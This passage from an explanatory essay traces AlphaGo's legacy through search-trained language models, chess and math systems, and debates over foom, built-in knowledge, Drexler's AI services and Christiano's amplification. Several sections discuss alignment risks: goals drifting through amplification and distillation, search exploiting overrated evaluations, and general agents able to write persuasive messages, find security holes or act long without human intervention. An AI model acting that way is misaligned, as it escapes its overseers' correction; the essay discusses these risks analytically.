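DeepSeek's other attempt used Monte Carlo tree search. It divided answers into parts, searched over the parts with the help of a value model, and trained on what the search found. Chess offers about 35 moves per turn, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers 100,000 options for each token, or $10^{50}$ possible strings of ten tokens. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, which risked getting it stuck among mediocre answers. The value model guided every step, and DeepSeek could not train one good enough to sustain improvement. It concluded that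 search with a pre-trained value model could improve answers, but repeated self-improvement through search remained a major challenge.

### Learning from search in words

A chess model from October 2026 makes the loop work in language, and its need for help from a chess network supports DeepSeek's diagnosis. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built the model, QUEEN, to play chess and explain its moves. It has about 4 billion weights and joins a small language model to a Leela chess network. At first, both parts keep their original weights while new connecting layers learn to pass Leela's internal numbers to the language model. These layers are trained on questions about where the pieces are and what they can do.

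QUEEN then goes through a loop modelled on AlphaZero's:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position after each of those moves.
3. A second language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position.
4. QUEEN trains to write the merged explanation directly, without looking at the later positions.

The merged explanation plays the same role as $\pi$, the target that AlphaZero derives from its visit counts. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, with one setback. Its final rating is far above those of the general models in the same test and close to the median grandmaster's rating of 2,730 on Lichess.

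The program used Stockfish to check every round. If all three candidate moves were mistakes, it replaced the worst with Stockfish's choice, and it discarded merged explanations whose main line was illegal or worse than the original one. The three-move limit kept the number of continuations manageable, and Stockfish evaluated them. DeepSeek had neither a short list of moves nor an evaluator of that quality. Search over text also works in AlphaProof because Lean checks it exactly and rejects invalid steps. These results don't overturn DeepSeek's finding for open-ended questions.

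QUEEN also relies on Leela to interpret the board. Without Leela, the first version of the model lost all 32 test games. Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test before the seven rounds of search training, so it does not show what those rounds could have achieved without Leela, although Novaknown's headline applies the result to the finished program. QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's choices, since it disagreed with Leela 54% of the time in positions where at least five moves were about equally good.

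However, putting the judgement into words makes QUEEN 290 points weaker than the Leela network inside it. Its explanations also misuse chess concepts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against 3.61, although Sol itself was the judge. Stockfish can correct bad moves during training, but it cannot check whether a sentence about a fork or a pin is true.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

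Specialist systems lead general language models by a wide margin in chess and Go, but in mathematics their lead lasted about a year. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* notes that general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

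The same study suggests that the two fields differ because of how models are trained. Mathematics and programming have large collections of good training text, built up over years of research, and answers that a program can often check. Chess records are also plentiful, but developers seldom give them much weight in training. A general model therefore has far more knowledge relevant to an Olympiad problem than to a chess position.

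The specialists' advantages also shrink in mathematics, because a proof has no short list of legal moves and even AlphaProof had to start from a language model. The contest in mathematics was between AlphaProof, which had to work in Lean, and another system built on a language model.

For the 2025 result, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both let their models reason at length, and DeepMind's system also explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before it answered. It would therefore be misleading to describe the result as a network alone beating a search. Such a system may use only one set of weights, but it runs them many thousands of times and needs some procedure to decide which attempts to keep. AlphaGo Zero similarly combines a single network with a search. The main difference from AlphaProof is that people had to read and grade the 2025 proofs, which were in ordinary language,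 while Lean could check AlphaProof's proofs automatically.

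## What has been concluded about specialised and general systems

Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, people were citing it as evidence in broader arguments about AI, mainly over how quickly general AI could emerge and how much of it humans would have to design by hand.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 over whether AI might "foom", meaning that one small project's AI improves so fast that it soon outperforms the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected AI to need accumulated knowledge and special-purpose parts from many companies.

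Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. A single laboratory, DeepMind, had used a simple design, discarded the Go tactics people had developed over centuries, and produced a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he argued that if even general AI had to progress slowly, one field at a time, a program without human generality should not have advanced this fast.

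Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool, like sorting algorithms and linear regression. Those also do particular jobs far better than people and are useful in many fields, but they had not brought general AI close. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that most of the work is in managing the complications. In an earlier exchange about AlphaGo, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that big single advances are rare and most value comes from many small ones. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

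Later Go programs support Yudkowsky's view that human knowledge adds little. The Go-specific inputs and shortcuts that Wu restored in KataGo reduced the self-play it needed by only about a third. A simple design can bring rapid gains, but it is also easy to copy, which makes a lasting advantage for one laboratory less likely. Wu trained KataGo on fewer than 30 GPUs less than two years after AlphaGo Zero appeared.

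Language models provide better evidence about generality. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a standard architecture and a lot of computation beat more specialised methods. General models have since reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and they can write software and play chess, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of centuries.

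Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero was a "foom", in which an AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky later wrote that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued, because general systems needed so little complexity. He added that AI could therefore reach interesting levels of ability without improving itself, which made it more plausible that progress might stay below superintelligence for a while.

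According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero is one example within Go, where two changes to the network's design added about 1,200 Elo points. But Hanson's claim is about a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

### Marcus and Sutton on built-in knowledge

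AlphaGo Zero uses a tree search that DeepMind's programmers wrote by hand, and without this search its network is rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo Zero as "built entirely out of neural nets" leaves out the search.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim by Silver and colleagues that their program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He argued that the program did not learn to search a tree, because its designers had built in that ability along with the rules. Its convolutional network was also built on the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the board. Marcus concluded that the program succeeded by combining learning with innate structure, and that AI researchers should study such structure openly. For AI that deals with the everyday world,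 he suggested building in ways to represent things like objects, places and causes.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same programs in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, he wrote, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. He named search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computation increases.

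Marcus therefore counts tree search as built-in structure, and Sutton counts it as a general method. They are asking different questions about the same parts:

| Part of a Go program | Does the program learn it? | Does it improve with more computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | No | Yes |
| Exact rules | No | No |
| Hand-coded ladder inputs | No | No |

The two agree about the network weights and the ladder inputs. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "knowledge" includes a method of thinking or only facts about the subject.

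Later programs have shown that some of what Marcus listed can be replaced. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves, and Liu and Wang's program reached about the level of the first AlphaGo with no search in training. But MuZero still has a handwritten tree search, and so do the strongest chess and Go programs. Stockfish's developers replaced its handmade evaluation with a learned network, as Sutton would predict, but kept a search full of chess programmers' rules of thumb.

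The value of built-in knowledge also depends on how long a researcher is willing to wait for cheaper hardware. KataGo's Go-specific inputs and shortcuts reduced the computation it needed by a factor of 1.55. If the computation available for a given price doubles every two years, cheaper hardware would make up for that saving in about 15 months. Making up for KataGo's whole advantage over ELF OpenGo, which was about fiftyfold, would take about 11 years. Only part of that advantage came from knowledge of Go, but a researcher with a small budget has good reason not to wait.

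*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program without a neural network that solves abstract puzzles by searching for short programs that explain the examples. Hand-designed pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. On a contest leaderboard for the same test, a combination of AlexNot and the previous year's winning neural network scored 31.53%. These results are evidence that built-in structure saves computation, but they do not show that learning requires it, because large general models score far higher.

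Language models make the dispute harder to settle because nobody writes rules of grammar or chess into them by hand, yet they learn from text that contains a great deal of human knowledge. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder says that robotics is also "falling to The Bitter Lesson" and expects it to follow language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. The first AlphaGo was trained in a similar way, but AlphaGo Zero was trained without imitation.

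### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general capability requires a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which people have access to many AI services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited resources and time. One service develops new ones, so the collection can grow to cover any task, including AI research. No single system has to understand everything or pursue long-term goals of its own.

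AlphaZero's single-game networks are good examples of specialised systems. Nothing outside the game helps such a network with its task, and the task ends when the game ends.

DeepMind's entry in the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad also looked like a set of services, with the work divided among people and three AI systems. A year later, general models did better without dividing the work this way.

Some companies still train specialised models as a step towards a general one. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a training recipe that several companies now use. They first train one shared model, then turn copies of it into specialists in different fields, and finally train a single student model to match all the specialists. Lambert's examples include DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models. Drexler expected specialised development, but this recipe produces one model with all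 the specialists' skills.

People use agents built from such models in the way Drexler described. A user assigns a task, such as fixing a program, and the agent works on it and then stops. Agents can also create specialised services, as when coding agents write chess engines that then run without them. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, expects future general systems to use specialised tools, such as AlphaFold for finding a protein's structure.

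Drexler's case for safety is weaker for agents that fix programs than for a collection of narrow systems. AlphaZero's chess network can only play chess, whereas an agent that fixes programs could also write persuasive messages or search for security holes. Only its training, its instructions and the limits on its access keep it to the assigned task.

### Amplification and distillation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a possible way to build AI that shares people's goals. In reinforcement learning, a program maximises a reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from something else. It has a procedure that makes any policy better, and it trains the policy to match the result:

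$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(A_n))$$

In AlphaGo Zero, $A_n$ is the network after $n$ rounds. *Amplification* is the search, and *distillation* is training the network to predict the move that the search selects.

Outside Go, $A$ might be a system that answers questions. To amplify it, a program could use one copy to break a hard question into parts, other copies to answer the parts, and another to combine the answers. Training would then teach the system to give the combined answer directly. Christiano argued that repeating this loop could make a well-meaning system very capable and keep it well-meaning, if thinking longer makes it smarter without changing its goals.

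For the system to keep its intended goals, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The first policy must already be close enough to what people intend.
2. Amplification must preserve those intentions while it adds ability.
3. Distillation must preserve them too, including in situations that training did not cover.

Christiano says that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would fail the second condition. A search picks the option its evaluation ranks highest, and the more options it examines, the more likely it is to pick one that the evaluation overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, but their ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated plan is then overrated by about 3.2 on average, while a plan chosen at random is not overrated on average.

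Breaking questions into parts avoids that kind of search, but Yudkowsky objected that a system made of well-meaning parts is not always well-meaning. If each copy handles one small step of a calculation, it may be that no copy can tell what the whole calculation is for.

The third condition may be the hardest. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader argued that ordinary supervised learning would make the distillation step unsafe, and that the safe kinds of learning might produce much weaker systems. This reader guessed that there was only a 30% chance that a laboratory could build general AI with the safe version of the method in at most ten times the time the fastest route would take. Christiano had earlier been more hopeful, guessing that there was perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for one class of state-of-the-art systems.

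KataGo misjudges large rings of stones, which is a concrete reason to worry about distillation. This is a failure of ability rather than of goals, but a network trained to copy good intentions could fail in the same way in situations its training rarely included.

Small errors can also accumulate. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, and nothing corrected failures, the chance of preserving them through 100 rounds would be about 37%.

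In Go, game results correct the network's errors, because the rules identify the winner of every finished game, even if both players move at random. Christiano calls this check a rollout, but the result comes from the self-play game itself. A network that overrates its position will lose more often than it predicted, and training will lower its estimates.

A question-answering system has no such check. If it gives a wrong answer and its copies agree when they work through the parts, training will reinforce that answer. Braun's chess program fell into a similar loop when it labelled unfinished games with its own estimates.

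Some other tasks also have reliable checks. Lean can verify a proof, and tests can catch many errors in a program. But there is no quick, exact test of whether advice to a patient was wise or a policy was fair.

QUEEN, the chess model that learns from its own merged explanations, applies Christiano's idea on a small scale. During training, Stockfish could check QUEEN's moves but not its explanations, which still misuse chess concepts.

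### Silver and Sutton on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton proposed that agents should get such checks from the world itself. They call AlphaZero's period an era of simulation, in which programs learned from exact models of games. They call the years of large language models an era of human data. Human data made systems more general, but Silver and Sutton think it cannot take a system far beyond what people already know.

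Silver and Sutton expect agents in the next era to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in separate conversations. The reward would come from measurable effects. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the agent would adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself for long periods. They also expect learning to be slower in some areas because real-world processes, such as drug trials, take time.

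Training has moved part of the way towards this. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computation than the initial training on text, and that agents practise in about a million environments. One of his examples is Reflection AI's model Beam. Its initial training used 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, and its reinforcement learning used 10,500 chips for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

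However, these environments are mostly tasks that developers set up in advance and a computer can check, so they resemble AlphaZero's games more than a lifetime of continuous learning. The models also still learn from human text first.

Sutton does not think the present approach is sufficient. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. AlphaZero could stop learning after training because its simulator was exact and the rules never changed. Sutton and Javed have founded a company together, and Silver started one after leaving Google DeepMind in January 2026.

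### AlphaGo after ten years

For the tenth anniversary of the match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis named three ingredients he considers critical for general AI: Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and the use of specialised tools. He also describes many scientific results as consequences of AlphaGo, including AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms.

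In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Sarah Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard methods, carefully engineered and run on a very large scale. She doubts that AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve inherited their ideas from it. AlphaFold is the clearer case, because it learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined and has no game-like search. AlphaEvolve does propose and test candidates, but that idea is much older and broader than AlphaGo's design.

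Dean also compares the descendants' results outside games. The general MuZero method improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and memory allocation on chips by about the same. Versions that DeepMind adapted to one kind of problem, such as AlphaTensor for matrix multiplication and AlphaDev for sorting, made improvements of 5% to 30%. This suggests that adapting the method helps, but the percentages measure different things on different problems, and nobody tried both approaches on the same problems.

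Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, believes that language models still lack what made the program good. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises an essay he wrote for MIT Technology Review. His main example is move 37 against Lee. The policy network put the probability of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that followed the network alone would have played something else. The search found that the move led to a better position.

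The PUCT rule shows how this is possible. With the constant of 5 that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, an unvisited move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 overtakes a competing move with a score of 0.1 after about 40,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero could run that many simulations in about ten seconds.

Graepel argues that a language model's written reasoning is only more next-token prediction. He says the model has no separate record of which ideas it has confirmed, doubted or rejected, and often invents an explanation after reaching its answer. He has left DeepMind to build a system that keeps such a record, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

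Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Pro much stronger at chess, and general models have written gold-medal proofs, so the claim that language models cannot reason is too strong. Criticism of their explanations is better supported, because LoGos, the language model trained on Go, often gave a wrong explanation for a correct move.

David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, objected that people also lack an inspectable record of their beliefs and make up explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people reason much better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that, in that case, giving language models similar tools should be enough.

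Graepel's plan uses language models to propose steps and help weigh evidence. It also requires an independent judge that scores each step by how much uncertainty it removes. In Go, the value network and the rules serve as the judge, but DeepSeek could not train a good enough judge for general reasoning.
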